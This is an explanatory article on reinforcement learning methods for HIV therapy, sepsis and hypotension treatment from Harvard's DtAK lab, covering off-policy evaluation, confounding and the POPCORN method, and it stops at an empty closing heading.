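# Reinforcement learning for HIV, sepsis and hypotension treatment at Harvard's DtAK Lab

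## Learning treatment policies from past patients' records

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning that deals with sequences of decisions, where each choice affects the next and the result may come only after many of them. Much of medicine works this way. A doctor picks a drug, watches the response and adjusts the treatment, and may not find out for weeks or years whether the whole course was a good one. Researchers have therefore tried to learn from hospital records which courses of treatment work best for which patients. They hope to find a policy, a rule that gives the probability of each treatment for a patient in a given condition.

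Harvard's Data to Actionable Knowledge Lab (DtAK), led by Finale Doshi-Velez, is one group doing this. The lab uses probabilistic methods to support decisions, and health is a main application. Its aims include learning policies from batches of varied data, using such data to estimate how good a policy is, and finding the limits of the decision support it can offer.

The lab's clinical work has depended on partners at other institutions. *Combining Kernel and Model Based Learning for HIV Therapy Selection* (Parbhoo, Bogojeska and colleagues, 2017) has authors from Harvard, the University of Basel, IBM Research in Zurich and the University of Siena. *Improving Sepsis Treatment Strategies by Combining Deep and Kernel-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Peng, Ding and colleagues, 2018) has authors from Harvard, Imperial College London and MIT. *POPCORN* (Futoma, Hughes and Doshi-Velez, 2020), which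 addresses hypotension, or dangerously low blood pressure, has authors from Harvard and Tufts University.

### Why these treatments are sequences

HIV patients take combinations of antiretroviral drugs for life. Repeated use of one combination encourages resistant strains of the virus, which persist in the body and can make similar drugs useless later. A combination that reduces the amount of virus quickly may therefore leave fewer treatment options years later.

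In intensive care, doctors face the same problem over hours. Sepsis is organ dysfunction caused by infection. Two common treatments are intravenous fluids, which restore blood volume, and vasopressors, which raise blood pressure mostly by narrowing blood vessels. Excess fluid builds up in the tissues and can damage organs well after blood pressure has recovered, and vasopressors harm some patients. Doctors also use both treatments for hypotension, which has many possible causes and no standard treatment strategy.

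### States, actions and rewards

In *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings*, Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues (2018) describe the sepsis problem in the usual terms of reinforcement learning. The state summarizes everything relevant about the patient at one moment, such as vital signs and laboratory results. The action is the treatment for the next four hours, which combines one of five fluid levels with one of five vasopressor levels, giving 25 choices. The reward is a number that scores the immediate result. They set it to zero until the end of the record, when it becomes +100 if the patient survives and −100 if not.

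Adding up the rewards gives the return. Most work discounts later rewards by a factor γ between 0 and 1, so that the discounted return is

$$R = \sum_{t} \gamma^t r_t .$$

The value of a policy is the average return over patients treated under it. With γ = 0.95 and a typical stay of 13 intervals, survival gives a return of 100 × 0.95¹³, or about 51, and death gives about −51. In a cohort where 21% of patients die, the clinicians' policy has a value of roughly 0.79 × 51 − 0.21 × 51, or 30.

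People have to choose all of these pieces, and the choices matter a good deal. Gottesman and colleagues sorted patients' current measurements into 100 clusters, treated the cluster as the state and learned a policy. When they repeated the clustering from other random starting points, the new policies agreed with the first on only about 26% of treatment choices. In a later commentary, *Guidelines for reinforcement learning in healthcare* (2019), Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues warned that a reward based only on blood pressure targets could produce a policy that overdoses patients on vasopressors and does lasting harm.

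### Hidden states and beliefs

The simplest mathematical model, the Markov decision process, assumes that the current state holds everything from the past that matters for the future, but a set of measurements rarely does. In a partially observed Markov decision process (POMDP), treatments change a hidden patient state, which doctors see only through imperfect measurements. A POMDP needs two sets of probabilities: T(s′ | s, a), the chance of moving from hidden state s to s′ under treatment a, and Ω(o | s′, a), the chance of then observing o.

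Since nobody sees the state, the policy works from a belief state: the probabilities of the possible hidden states, given the patient's history so far. Bayes' rule updates it after each treatment and measurement:

$$b_{t+1}(s') = \frac{\Omega(o \mid s', a)\sum_{s} T(s' \mid s, a)\, b_t(s)}{\Pr(o \mid b_t, a)} .$$

An invented example shows the two steps. Suppose an HIV patient's virus has a 0.8 probability of being susceptible to the current drugs and a 0.2 probability of being resistant. Over the next six months, a susceptible virus has a 10% chance of becoming resistant, and a resistant virus stays resistant. Before any new test, the belief is therefore 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72 for susceptible and 0.28 for resistant. The test then shows a high viral load, which happens 10% of the time with a susceptible virus and 70% of the time with a resistant one. Multiplying each belief by the matching test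 probability gives 0.072 and 0.196. Dividing each by their sum, 0.268, gives a new belief of about 0.27 for susceptible and 0.73 for resistant. Resistance is now more likely, but the patient's earlier history still affects the result through the starting probability of 0.8.

### Estimating a policy's value from old records

In a game or simulator, a program can learn by trying actions and seeing what happens, but nobody can let it experiment on septic patients that way. Zhao (2026) found in a review of the field, *The Evidence Ladder for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare*, that most healthcare work still learns from fixed records for this reason. This approach is usually called batch or offline reinforcement learning.

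The records show how patients fared under their clinicians' decisions, but the new policy would have made different ones. Off-policy evaluation tries to estimate the new policy's value from those records, and its basic method is reweighting.

Suppose a new policy gives a certain vasopressor dose with probability 0.6 to patients in a certain condition, while clinicians gave it with probability 0.2. Patients who got that dose are a third as common in the records as they would be under the new policy, so each should count 0.6 / 0.2 = 3 times. Multiplying the ratios over a whole stay gives the patient's importance weight, which is the probability of the recorded treatments under the new policy divided by their probability under the clinicians' policy. Ten decisions in a row with a ratio of 3 give a weight of 3¹⁰, or 59,049. A single treatment that the new policy would never give makes the weight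 zero. If the new policy favours a treatment that clinicians never gave, there are no records of it to reweight.

The 0.2 is itself an estimate, because hospitals do not record the probability that a doctor would have chosen each option. Researchers must infer this behaviour policy from what doctors did for similar patients. Peng and colleagues took the 300 past patient states closest to the current one and counted the treatments. Futoma and colleagues used 100 neighbours and a similarity measure they built with an intensive care physician. It gives blood pressure and urine output, for example, more weight than platelet count. If 20 of the 100 neighbours received a treatment, its estimated probability is 0.2.

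Small errors in the estimated probabilities compound quickly. If the estimate were 0.15 instead of 0.2, the ratio would be 4 instead of 3, and after ten steps the weight would be about 18 times too large. *Behaviour Policy Estimation in Off-Policy Policy Evaluation* (Raghu, Gottesman and colleagues, 2018) measured the effect in a simulated navigation task with a known behaviour policy. An average error of 0.06 in the probabilities could shift the estimated value by more than 50%.

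The same researchers, including Doshi-Velez, compared ways of estimating the behaviour policy on sepsis records. They scored each method by the distance between its treatment probabilities and a reference, on a scale from 0 to 1. For the sickest patients, the distance was 0.43 for a neural network and 0.20 for a nearest-neighbour method. This comparison somewhat favours the nearest-neighbour method, since the reference also came from counting neighbours, in held-out data. In a more convincing test, Raghu and colleagues split the patients into two groups and used one group's records to estimate the value of the other group's treatment policy, which they could check against the outcomes. With weighted importance sampling, the mean squared error on random splits was 2.48 for nearest neighbours and 4.04 for the neural network.

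With weights in hand, there are several ways to combine them. Plain importance sampling multiplies each patient's return by the weight and averages over all patients. If the behaviour policy is right, this is unbiased, meaning correct on average over many possible datasets, but one patient with a weight of 59,049 can swamp everyone else in the dataset at hand. Weighted importance sampling divides by the sum of the weights instead of the number of patients, so that the result is a true weighted average and stays within the range of the observed returns. Futoma and colleagues used a version that does this separately at each time step:

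$$\hat V = \sum_t \gamma^t\, \frac{\sum_n \rho_{nt}\, r_{nt}}{\sum_n \rho_{nt}},$$

where $r_{nt}$ is patient n's reward at step t and $\rho_{nt}$ is the weight from the decisions up to then. The price is some bias, which shrinks as the data grow.

The doubly robust estimator adds a predictive model to importance sampling. *Doubly Robust Off-policy Value Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning* (Jiang and Li, 2015) extended it from single decisions to sequences. The estimator starts with the model's prediction of how the patient would do under the new policy, then adds the weight times the model's error on what actually happened. If the model is good, the weights multiply only small errors. Suppose that, for a single decision, the model predicts a return of 5 under the new policy and 4 for the treatment the patient received. If the patient's actual return was 4.5 and the weight is 3, the estimate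 is 5 + 3 × (4.5 − 4) = 6.5. Plain importance sampling would give 3 × 4.5 = 13.5.

The estimator is called doubly robust because, with enough data, its estimate is sound if either the model or the estimated behaviour policy is correct. If both are wrong, there is no such guarantee. Even a perfect model cannot remove the variance caused by chance in the patient's course.

### How many patients an estimate rests on

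Large weights mean that a few patients carry the result. The effective sample size (ESS) puts a number on this:

$$\text{ESS} = \frac{\left(\sum_n w_n\right)^2}{\sum_n w_n^2}.$$

If nine of ten patients have a weight of 1 and the tenth has a weight of 9, the weights sum to 18 and their squares sum to 90. The effective sample size (ESS) is 18² / 90 = 3.6, so the ten records carry about as much information as 3.6 equally weighted ones. The tenth patient has half of the total weight.

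The figure can be far lower in real sepsis data. When Gottesman and colleagues tested a learned policy on 3,855 patients in 2018, an average of only 25 had any weight. They called this count the effective sample size, and the formula above can never give a higher number. Those 25 patients were also unrepresentative. Their stays averaged 3.7 intervals, against 13 for the whole group, because clinicians have fewer chances to disagree with the policy during a short stay. Even a policy that always picked the clinicians' most common treatment left only 167 patients with any weight.

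The problem arose partly because these policies were deterministic, allowing only one treatment per state. A policy keeps more patients if it spreads its probability over several treatments or stays near current practice. This is one reason the lab's later methods use action restriction, which forbids treatments that clinicians rarely or never gave to similar patients.

With so few usable records, the result can depend on the choice of estimator. In the same experiment, plain importance sampling gave values many orders of magnitude outside the possible range of ±100. A model fitted to the data gave about 70, although a value near 50 would already mean that no patient died. The learned policy scored higher than the physicians under the weighted doubly robust estimate, which relies partly on that optimistic model, but not under weighted importance sampling, which uses no model. Weighted importance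 sampling also gave its highest score to a policy of never treating anyone, because the only patients who could be used to evaluate that policy had received neither fluids nor vasopressors and were less ill to begin with.

High variance is still a problem with much larger datasets. Rhee (2026), in *Confounding Masquerading as Improvement*, studied drug choice after stroke in 44,894 Korean patients and found an effective sample size of 0.21%, too low for importance sampling.

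### Hidden confounding

More patients would reduce the variance but not the confounding, which arises when something, such as severity of illness, influences both the treatment and the outcome. As Gottesman and colleagues explain in the 2019 guidelines, very sick patients may receive fluids earlier and still do worse, which makes early fluids look harmful. Analysts can adjust for severity as far as the record captures it, and the confounding that remains is called hidden confounding.

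A helpful drug can look harmful in patient records when doctors act on signs that nobody writes down. Suppose 100 patients have identical records, but 50 of them look worse at the bedside. Doctors give a vasopressor to 40 of those 50 and to only 10 of the others. The drug cuts the risk of death from 50% to 40% in the worse-looking group and from 20% to 10% in the other. Then 17 of the 50 treated patients die, and 13 of the 50 untreated, so the drug seems to raise mortality from 26% to 34%. Importance weights do not correct this. Half of the patients got the drug and their records are identical, so under a policy of always treating, every treated patient gets the same weight of 2. The estimated mortality stays at 34%, when the true figure would be 25%.

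Gottesman and colleagues saw a related distortion in their 2018 sepsis experiments. The learned policies tended to recommend minimal treatment for the sickest patients. Nearly all such patients in the data had received aggressive treatment, and many had died. Hardly any had gone untreated, so the data gave the algorithm no evidence that withholding treatment would be worse.

No statistical test can establish that a dataset contains every confounder, so clinicians have to judge whether the record includes the information they act on. Agreement among several estimators offers little reassurance, because they share the same assumptions about the data, as Zhao points out.

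Illness severity can bias results even when it is in the record. In Rhee's stroke study, a reward built from disability at three months and early worsening made the learned policy look better than the physicians by 0.0101 (p = 0.0002). Rhee then subtracted the part of the reward that a model could predict from the patient's condition before treatment. The advantage fell to 0.0025, which chance could easily produce (p = 0.291). The first estimate had passed a standard check for unmeasured confounding, but that check does not test the reward.

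## Combining similar patients with a model: HIV and sepsis

Past records can guide a treatment choice in two ways. A kernel method finds the patients most similar to the new one and recommends what worked for them. A model-based method uses all the records to learn how patients respond to treatment, then searches for the course that should work best. Kernel methods do well when there are many close matches and badly for unusual patients, whose nearest neighbours may not resemble them much. A simple model misses a lot of detail, but it can still give a sensible answer for a patient unlike any in the data.

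In their 2017 work on HIV, Parbhoo and colleagues used both similar patients and a model. They built a mixture of experts, in which a gating function chooses between policies for each patient. They used data on 32,960 of the more than 65,000 HIV patients in the EuResist database. The system chose among the 312 most common drug combinations, which draw on 20 drugs.

### Matching patients by drug history

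The kernel, which Bogojeska and others had developed in 2012, starts by comparing drug combinations. HIV drugs fall into five groups that attack the virus in different ways, and particular mutations make the virus resistant to particular drugs. For two combinations z and z′, let $u_g$ and $u'_g$ be the sets of resistance mutations for their drugs in group g. The similarity within that group is the number of mutations in both sets divided by the number in either:

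$$\text{sim}_g(z,z') = \frac{|u_g \cap u'_g|}{|u_g \cup u'_g|}.$$

If one set has four mutations, the other has five and they share three, the similarity is 3/6, or 0.5. The similarity of the two combinations is the average over the five groups. Two different drugs therefore count as nearly the same if the same mutations cause resistance to both.

The method then compares whole treatment histories using an alignment algorithm that biologists developed for protein and DNA sequences, with each drug combination treated as a letter. The algorithm lines up two patients' sequences so that similar combinations match in order, and it always matches their most recent combinations. Patients count as similar if they took similar drugs in a similar order.

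Bogojeska's version predicted whether a combination would bring the viral load below 400 copies per millilitre after at least 21 days. Parbhoo and colleagues kept a policy of this kind for comparison and trained another on the total of all later rewards. Their reward at each visit was

$$r_t = \begin{cases} 5 + 0.6\log T_t - 0.2\,|M_t| & \text{if the virus is undetectable,}\\ -0.7\log V_t + 0.6\log T_t - 0.2\,|M_t| & \text{otherwise,}\end{cases}$$

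where $V_t$ is the viral load, $T_t$ is the count of CD4 cells (immune cells that HIV destroys) and $|M_t|$ is the number of mutations. If the logarithms are to base 10, getting from 10,000 copies to an undetectable level is worth 7.8 points at a single visit, while an extra mutation costs only 0.2. Resistance does most of its damage to the score later, when the drugs stop suppressing the virus, so a policy has to look years ahead to take it seriously.

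### Planning with a hidden-state model

The other expert is a POMDP with seven hidden states and six-month time steps. Its observations include the viral load, the CD4 count and 70 resistance mutations.

The researchers treated the model's probabilities as uncertain. If three of four patients in some state improved on a treatment, the natural estimate of the chance of improvement is 0.75. Improvement in 300 of 400 patients would give the same estimate with far more confidence. A Bayesian POMDP accounts for this difference by storing the counts and planning with a sample of models consistent with those counts, rather than a single best guess.

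Planning works by forward search. From the current belief state b, the program branches on each treatment a and each observation o that might follow, updates the belief and repeats. The value of a treatment is

$$Q(b,a) = R(b,a) + \gamma \sum_o \Pr(o \mid b,a)\,\max_{a'} Q(b^{ao},a'),$$

where R is the expected immediate reward and $b^{ao}$ is the belief after giving a and observing o. In the 2017 study the search covered ten steps, or five years.

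### Choosing between the two HIV policies

The gate was a random forest, a classifier that combines the votes of many decision trees (here, 500). Its inputs included the patient's age, viral load, mutations, length of treatment history and distance from similar patients. The paper does not explain how the researchers decided which expert was right for each training patient. This omission matters because the data contain only the result of the treatment the patient took.

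On 3,000 test patients, the estimated total rewards over five years were as follows.

| Policy | Doubly robust | Weighted importance sampling | Importance sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | −2.31 | −2.80 | −3.48 |
| Short-term kernel | 2.17 | 2.15 | 2.14 |
| Long-term kernel | 9.48 | 6.74 | 5.42 |
| POMDP | 6.34 | 6.76 | 4.36 |
| Mixture | 11.47 | 11.23 | 12.25 |

Training the kernel on long-term rewards made a large difference under every estimator. The mixture scored higher than either expert alone, which suggests the two err on different patients. The gate selected the POMDP about 26% of the time, mostly for patients with long histories or few close matches. This fits the original idea, since long treatment histories tend to be unusual.

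The table has no row for the clinicians, so it doesn't show whether the mixture would have done better than the patients' own doctors. It also omits the effective sample size (ESS), which may have been small. If a policy picked one combination per visit and doctors agreed with it half the time, independently at each visit, only about three of the 3,000 test patients (3,000 × 0.5¹⁰) would have followed it for ten visits. The actual policies may have been less rigid, but the published scores don't show how many patients counted toward them.

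### Mixing predictions instead of policies

A mixture of policies can recommend a drug but cannot forecast what will happen to the patient who takes it. Parbhoo, Gottesman and colleagues (2018), in *Improving counterfactual reasoning with kernelised dynamic mixing models*, therefore moved the mixing one level down. For a patient with history h, they combined the two methods' predictions of the next observation o:

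$$\Omega(o \mid h) = \theta(h)\,\Omega_m(o \mid h) + \bigl(1-\theta(h)\bigr)\,\Omega_k(o \mid h).$$

Here $\Omega_m$ is the POMDP's prediction, $\Omega_k$ is the kernel's and θ(h) is a weight between 0 and 1. A small neural network computes the weight from the history's length and its similarity to other histories in the data.

This version also has a clear way to train the gate, because the next observation is in the records. The researchers checked how much probability each method had given to what actually happened, and set the target weight to

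$$\theta = \frac{e^{\Omega_m}}{e^{\Omega_m}+e^{\Omega_k}}.$$

If the POMDP gave the true observation a probability of 0.6 and the kernel gave it 0.2, the target is about 0.60, which favours the POMDP but still gives the kernel some weight.

To simulate a patient's future, the program draws an observation from the mixed prediction, adds it to the history, updates the belief and draws again. The planner searches over these simulated futures. The computation needed grows quickly, since two steps with 312 options give 97,344 pairs of treatments, and the researchers looked only five steps ahead. They also calculated rewards using only the POMDP.

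The researchers first tested the method on an artificial problem with a known answer. Two types of patients needed opposite treatments at the second step, and the POMDP could not tell the types apart. Mixing predictions found the best policy in 92% of 250 test cases, compared with 87% for mixing policies.

For HIV, the doubly robust score was 12.47 ± 1.38 for mixed predictions and 11.52 ± 1.31 for mixed policies, a small difference given the reported spreads. The difference was larger under weighted importance sampling, where the scores were 14.25 and 12.25. The mixed-prediction policy also agreed with treatment guidelines 81% of the time, compared with 76% for mixed policies.

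Simulation can help avoid an unnecessary change of drugs, as it did for one patient who had a viral load of 589 copies per millilitre and started on a standard first-line combination. The simulator predicted that the virus would become undetectable, reappear briefly at 12 months and then fall again, so the simulator's policy kept the patient on the same drugs. The policy mixture switched to a more aggressive second-line combination at 12 months, which would have used up a future treatment option in response to a harmless blip. Parbhoo and colleagues reported many similar cases, and a doctor can at least inspect such a forecast before accepting the recommendation.

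The mixture's forecasts were better on average, but not by a wide margin. For HIV, the mixture was significantly more accurate than the POMDP at four of the five steps and than the kernel at two, with p-values between 0.041 and 0.047. These tests compare forecasts with outcomes under the treatments patients received. Nobody can check the forecasts for treatments patients did not receive, and planning depends on those forecasts.

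The same paper applied the method to 18,200 sepsis patients. Every four hours, the program chose among 100 combinations of fluids, vasopressors, sedation and ventilation, planning 20 hours ahead. The score summed the predicted log-odds of death, so lower was better. Mixed predictions scored −1.87, mixed policies −1.42, the kernel −0.88 and the POMDP 1.73. The paper again gave no score for the clinicians. At least a third of the importance weights were above zero, but this doesn't show how evenly the weight was spread.

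The HIV scores from 2017 and 2018 are not comparable. Both studies used the same reward and the same number of patients, but the later one covered 30 months instead of five years and used a POMDP with 30 states instead of seven. The random policy scored −2.31 in 2017 and −7.31 in 2018. The policy mixture scored about the same in both studies, 11.47 and 11.52, but the second result does not replicate the first, because the totals cover different lengths of time.

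### A deep network for sepsis

Komorowski and colleagues published the AI Clinician, a well-known forerunner of later sepsis research, in *Nature Medicine* in 2018. They sorted patients into discrete states, estimated a Markov decision process from patient records and used it to learn a policy for giving fluids and vasopressors. Their model treats a patient's current measurements as a full summary of the patient's past.

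Peng and colleagues took each patient's history into account. They used data on 15,415 adults, 1,880 of whom died, from MIMIC-III, a public intensive care database. They trained a long short-term memory network (LSTM), a neural network that reads data in sequence, to compress each patient's history into 128 numbers and reconstruct the original measurements from them. Those numbers served as the patient's state. The treatments were the usual 25 combinations of fluids and vasopressors, chosen every four hours.

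Because death or survival comes only at the end, they gave a reward at every step for lowering the patient's predicted risk. If f(o) is the predicted probability of death given current measurements o, and o′ are the next measurements, the reward is the fall in log-odds:

$$r = \log\frac{f(o)}{1-f(o)} - \log\frac{f(o')}{1-f(o')}.$$

A fall in risk from 20% to 10% earns a reward of about 0.81. Without discounting, the intermediate terms cancel, so the rewards for a whole stay add up to the starting log-odds minus the final log-odds. The policy's value is therefore on the scale of the risk model's log-odds and is not a survival rate. The risk model classified 73.1% of test cases correctly.

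The kernel policy finds the 300 most similar states, keeps the patients who survived and copies their treatments in proportion. The other expert is a deep Q-network, a neural network that estimates the total future reward Q(s,a) of giving treatment a in state s. Training pushes its estimates towards

$$Q(s,a) = r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a').$$

The maximum runs over all 25 treatments, including some that such patients hardly ever received. If the network overestimates the value of one of those, the data contain little to correct the error. Peng and colleagues therefore barred the network from treatments that were rare among similar patients.

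A gate then blends the two policies. It calculates the kernel's weight from nine features, including age, organ failure score and distance from similar patients. The researchers tuned the gate to maximize the weighted doubly robust estimate of the policy's value, and kept the best of 1,000 random starts. They scored the final policy on separate test patients but with the same kind of estimator, so the tuning could have fitted the gate to that estimator's errors.

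### What the sepsis scores rest on

The clinicians' policy had an estimated value of 3.76, the kernel 4.46 and the deep network 4.23. The mixture scored 5.03 or 5.72, depending on which predictive model the estimator used. When the state included only current measurements, without the history summary, the kernel's score fell to 3.73, slightly below the clinicians', and the mixture's fell to 3.93 or 4.31.

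Taken literally, the gap between 5.72 and 3.76 means that patients' predicted odds of death under the mixture would be about one-seventh of those under the clinicians. It is hard to believe that changing two treatments could have so large an effect. The researchers also randomly resampled the test patients 1,000 times, and in some of these samples the mixture's advantage disappeared or reversed.

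The test set had roughly 3,850 patients. About 90% of their importance weights were above zero, but a few patients each had around a tenth of the total weight. One such patient limits the effective sample size (ESS) to at most 100, and three limit it to at most 33.

The policies also give reason for caution. The deep network recommended the maximum dose of both fluids and vasopressors 3.8 times as often as clinicians gave it. But the kernel recommended no treatment about twice as often as clinicians gave none, and it recommended vasopressors very rarely. Peng and colleagues suspected that the survivors whose treatment it copied had been healthier to begin with.

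For example, suppose that among 200 similar patients, 100 looked well and received no vasopressor, and 95 of them survived. The other 100 looked worse and received one, and 60 of them survived. The kernel copies the treatment of the 155 survivors, so it recommends the drug 39% of the time, less often than the doctors gave it, even if the drug helped everyone who got it. The mixture's recommendations matched the kernel's in 87% of cases, so they had much of the same bias.

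### How the sepsis policies depend on design choices

Other reasonable design choices might have led the system to give quite different advice. Lu, Shahn and colleagues, including Doshi-Velez, tested this for the deep network in *Is Deep Reinforcement Learning Ready for Practical Applications in Healthcare?* (2020), using data from 7,956 sepsis patients in MIMIC-III. They changed one design choice at a time and compared the treatments that the network recommended.

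Leaving past treatment out of the patient's state raised the recommended vasopressor doses by a factor of 1.6 to 1.8 and fluids by a factor of 1.7 to 3.1. A plausible reason is that patients who have already had a lot of fluid tend to do worse, and doctors tend to give them less from then on. A network with no information about the earlier fluid would therefore overestimate the benefit of giving more. Lu and colleagues listed Peng's system among those with this flaw, although its inputs did include vasopressor dose and total fluid.

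Other changes had large effects without any such explanation. Moving from one-hour to four-hour steps made the network recommend vasopressors 40% more often. Replacing the LSTM with a similar type of network increased the use of fluids. Even a new random starting point changed how often the network recommended vasopressors. The estimated value stayed about the same, so it could not be used to choose between the versions. The network was also five to seven times as likely as doctors to recommend vasopressors for the least ill patients, and it rarely recommended the high doses that doctors commonly gave the sickest ones.

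Lu and colleagues did not test the full mixture, which mostly followed the kernel. But the kernel and the gate used the same history summary and four-hour steps, so they may have some of the same problem.

Later work has raised more doubts about the four-hour step. In *Exploring Time-Step Size in Reinforcement Learning for Sepsis Treatment*, Sun got the best and most stable results overall with steps of one or two hours. *The impact of temporal resampling on the safety of clinical reinforcement learning* used a simulated trial and found that policies trained on fixed time steps adapted poorly when decisions came at irregular times. Standard evaluation on past records missed this problem if the records used the same fixed steps.

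*Position: Reinforcement Learning in Dynamic Treatment Regimes Needs Critical Reassessment* (2024) reports more than 17,000 evaluation experiments on a public sepsis dataset, in which random policies scored higher than learned ones under some rewards and evaluation methods. A random policy is the weakest comparison in both HIV studies, so beating it is a minimum requirement, and for sepsis even that can depend on how researchers set up the test.

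### A narrower question in more hospitals

In *Optimal Vasopressin Initiation in Septic Shock*, Kalimouttou, Kennedy and colleagues (2025) studied a simpler decision. For patients already receiving norepinephrine, the usual first vasopressor, the only choice each hour was whether to add a second one, vasopressin. With two options instead of 25, there are more records of each. They learned a rule from 3,608 patients in California and tested it on 10,217 patients from 227 hospitals in other datasets.

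The rule recommended vasopressin for 87% of these patients, while doctors had given it to 31%. When treatment matched the rule, the odds of dying in hospital were 19% lower (odds ratio 0.81, 95% confidence interval 0.73 to 0.91). This is better evidence than a score from one hospital's records, but it still comes from past decisions. Among patients who received vasopressin and for whom the rule recommended it, only 14% started it in the hour the rule chose.

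The result also lost statistical significance when Kalimouttou and colleagues used two-hour steps, gave equal weight to each part of the reward or lowered the discount factor from 0.99 to 0.95. Natalie Achamallah, who directs critical care education at Cottage Health, said in CHEST Physician's *study shows earlier vasopressin initiation for sepsis reduced in hospital mortality* that the study does not show that reinforcement learning makes better decisions than clinicians. Achamallah took the study as support for starting vasopressin earlier, as guidelines already advise.

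Hidden confounding could explain part of the benefit. *Unmasking Toxic Mimicry in Medical Offline Reinforcement Learning for ICU Sepsis Management* (2026) notes that doctors often stop vasopressors because a dying patient is moving to comfort care, which the data do not label. Across studies, between 0% and 84% of patients who died in intensive care had life-sustaining treatment withdrawn. A patient in comfort care would usually not start vasopressin and would probably die. Because the rule nearly always recommends vasopressin, that patient's care would usually go against it. Enough such cases would make following the rule look protective even if vasopressin did nothing. Kalimouttou and colleagues themselves calculated that a fairly modest confounder could account for the whole association. It would have to make death about 1.46 times as likely and make treatment that matched the rule less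 likely by the same factor.

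## POPCORN: training a patient model for the decisions it must support

Parbhoo and colleagues built their HIV planner in two stages. They first fitted a POMDP to the patient records by finding the parameters that give the recorded measurements the highest probability, or likelihood. They then searched the fitted model for good treatments. The first stage did not account for which measurements matter for treatment.

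Futoma and colleagues wanted models with only a handful of hidden states, which need less data and which doctors can inspect. But a small model has to leave out things that a large enough model could describe, and the patterns that most improve its fit may have nothing to do with the treatment decision. They developed POPCORN (Partially Observed Prediction Constrained Reinforcement Learning) to address this by training the model for prediction and treatment at the same time.

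### How a good fit can lead to bad decisions

In a standard test problem that shows what goes wrong, a tiger is behind one of two doors and the other door is safe. At each step the program can open a door, which ends the trial, or listen for evidence of where the tiger is. Opening the safe door earns 1 point, opening the tiger's door loses 5, and listening loses 0.1. Opening a door at random loses 2 points on average, and opening a door gains points on average only if it is at least 83% likely to be safe.

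In Futoma and colleagues' version, listening produces two numbers. The first is a useful signal, centred on 0 or 1 depending on which door is safe, with a standard deviation of 0.3. The second is noise, centred on 0 or 1 depending on a coin flip before each trial, with a standard deviation of 0.1. A full description needs four hidden states, one for each combination of safe door and coin flip, but the model has only two.

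Some arithmetic shows which number the two states will end up describing. If both states use the same bell curve for a number, that curve has to cover both centres. Its variance is 0.25, from the gap between the centres, plus the variance around each one. If each state covers one centre instead, the curves are narrower and the data more probable. Once it is clear which state applies, the average gain in log-likelihood per observation is

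$$\ln\frac{\sqrt{0.25+0.1^2}}{0.1}\approx 1.63 \quad\text{for the noise,}\qquad \ln\frac{\sqrt{0.25+0.3^2}}{0.3}\approx 0.66 \quad\text{for the signal.}$$

These gains, in nats (natural-log units), mean that likelihood alone favours using both states for the noise. The fitted model predicts well, but it cannot use listening to infer anything about the tiger.

### Adding the policy's value to the objective

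POPCORN looks for the best-fitting model among those that lead to a good enough policy:

$$\max_\theta\; \mathcal{L}(\theta)\quad\text{subject to}\quad V(\pi_\theta)\ge\epsilon .$$

Here θ stands for the model's parameters, $\mathcal{L}$ is the log-likelihood of the records, $\pi_\theta$ is the policy that comes from solving the model, V is that policy's estimated value and ε is the lowest value an expert would accept. Because constrained problems like this are hard to solve directly, the researchers used a penalty form:

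$$\max_\theta\; \mathcal{L}(\theta)+\lambda V(\pi_\theta).$$

With λ = 0 this is ordinary two-stage training. With a very large λ the fit hardly counts, and the result approaches value-only training. The researchers tried several values of λ in between. They divided the log-likelihood by the number of recorded measurements so that a given λ would have roughly the same effect in different datasets. In the tiger problem, moving the two states from the noise to the signal lowers the log-likelihood by about 0.48 nats per measurement, half the difference between 1.63 and 0.66. POPCORN's objective will be higher with the signal if λ times the gain in policy value exceeds this loss.

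### One step of training

Each step starts with the current parameters, which are the transition probabilities and the mean and variance of every measurement for each state and treatment. The program first calculates the likelihood of the records, summing over all the hidden states patients might have been in.

It then solves the model for a policy by point-based value iteration. The best expected return from a belief state b has the form

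$$V(b)=\max_{\alpha}\; b\cdot\alpha ,$$

where each vector α lists the return of one plan in each hidden state. Opening the first door has the vector (1, −5), for example. If that door is 90% likely to be safe, the plan is worth 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 5 = 0.4. Finding the best plan for every possible belief would take far too long, so the algorithm works with a limited set of beliefs, spread over those that could come up in practice.

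Training relies on measuring how a small change in the parameters would change the policy. This is difficult when the policy is built by choosing the single best plan, because most small changes leave the choice the same and a few switch it abruptly. Futoma and colleagues replaced these choices with a softmax, which gives an option with value $x_i$ a weight proportional to $e^{x_i/0.01}$. If two options are worth 0.70 and 0.69, the better one gets 73% of the weight. If they are worth 0.70 and 0.65, it gets 99%. With the softmax, the policy changes smoothly with the parameters. It also gives some probability to more than one treatment, which makes the policy easier to evaluate from old records.

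To estimate the policy's value, the program next works out each patient's belief states from the record and finds the probability that the policy would have given each recorded treatment. It then reweights the recorded rewards with the stepwise weighted importance sampling described earlier. Futoma, Hughes and Doshi-Velez explained in *Prediction-Constrained POMDPs*, a 2018 workshop paper on an early version of the method, that the model's own forecast is unreliable because a wrong model can predict arbitrarily high rewards.

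Finally, the program calculates how the whole objective would change with each parameter and adjusts the parameters slightly to increase it. This update excludes the model's reward function. The researchers fitted that separately to the recorded rewards so that training could not improve the score by inflating the reward function.

Solving the model from scratch at every training step would be slow, so the program keeps its last solution and improves it with one to five rounds of value iteration. It starts over only every 250 or 500 steps. Training can also get stuck on a mediocre answer, so the researchers ran it from 25 random starting points and kept the result with the best training score.

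### Why real records needed another penalty

The value estimates were reliable in simulations, but on hospital data they had too much variance to be usable. Long records are one likely reason. Tiger trials had at most 15 steps, while a hypotension record could have 71 decisions. Even if the new policy were only 1.1 times as likely as the clinicians to give each recorded treatment, the weight after 71 decisions would be about 870.

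Training can make this worse, because it searches for policies with high estimates. One way to get a high estimate is to put nearly all the weight on a few patients who happened to do well. Futoma and colleagues therefore added a penalty for a small effective sample size (ESS):

$$\max_\theta\; \mathcal{L}(\theta)+\lambda\left[V(\pi_\theta)-\frac{\lambda_{\text{ESS}}}{\sqrt{\text{ESS}(\theta)}}\right].$$

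POPCORN sets $\lambda_{\text{ESS}}$ to 4 for the hospital data. An effective sample size (ESS) of 100 then lowers the estimated value by 0.4, and an ESS of 10,000 lowers it by 0.04. POPCORN also bars treatments that similar patients had rarely received.

The ESS in this formula is a total over all time steps, so it can hide a small ESS at later steps. Over 71 steps, a total of 7,100 could mean 100 patients at every step, or thousands in the first few hours and almost none by the third day, since the weights grow more uneven with each decision.

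### Tests with a known answer

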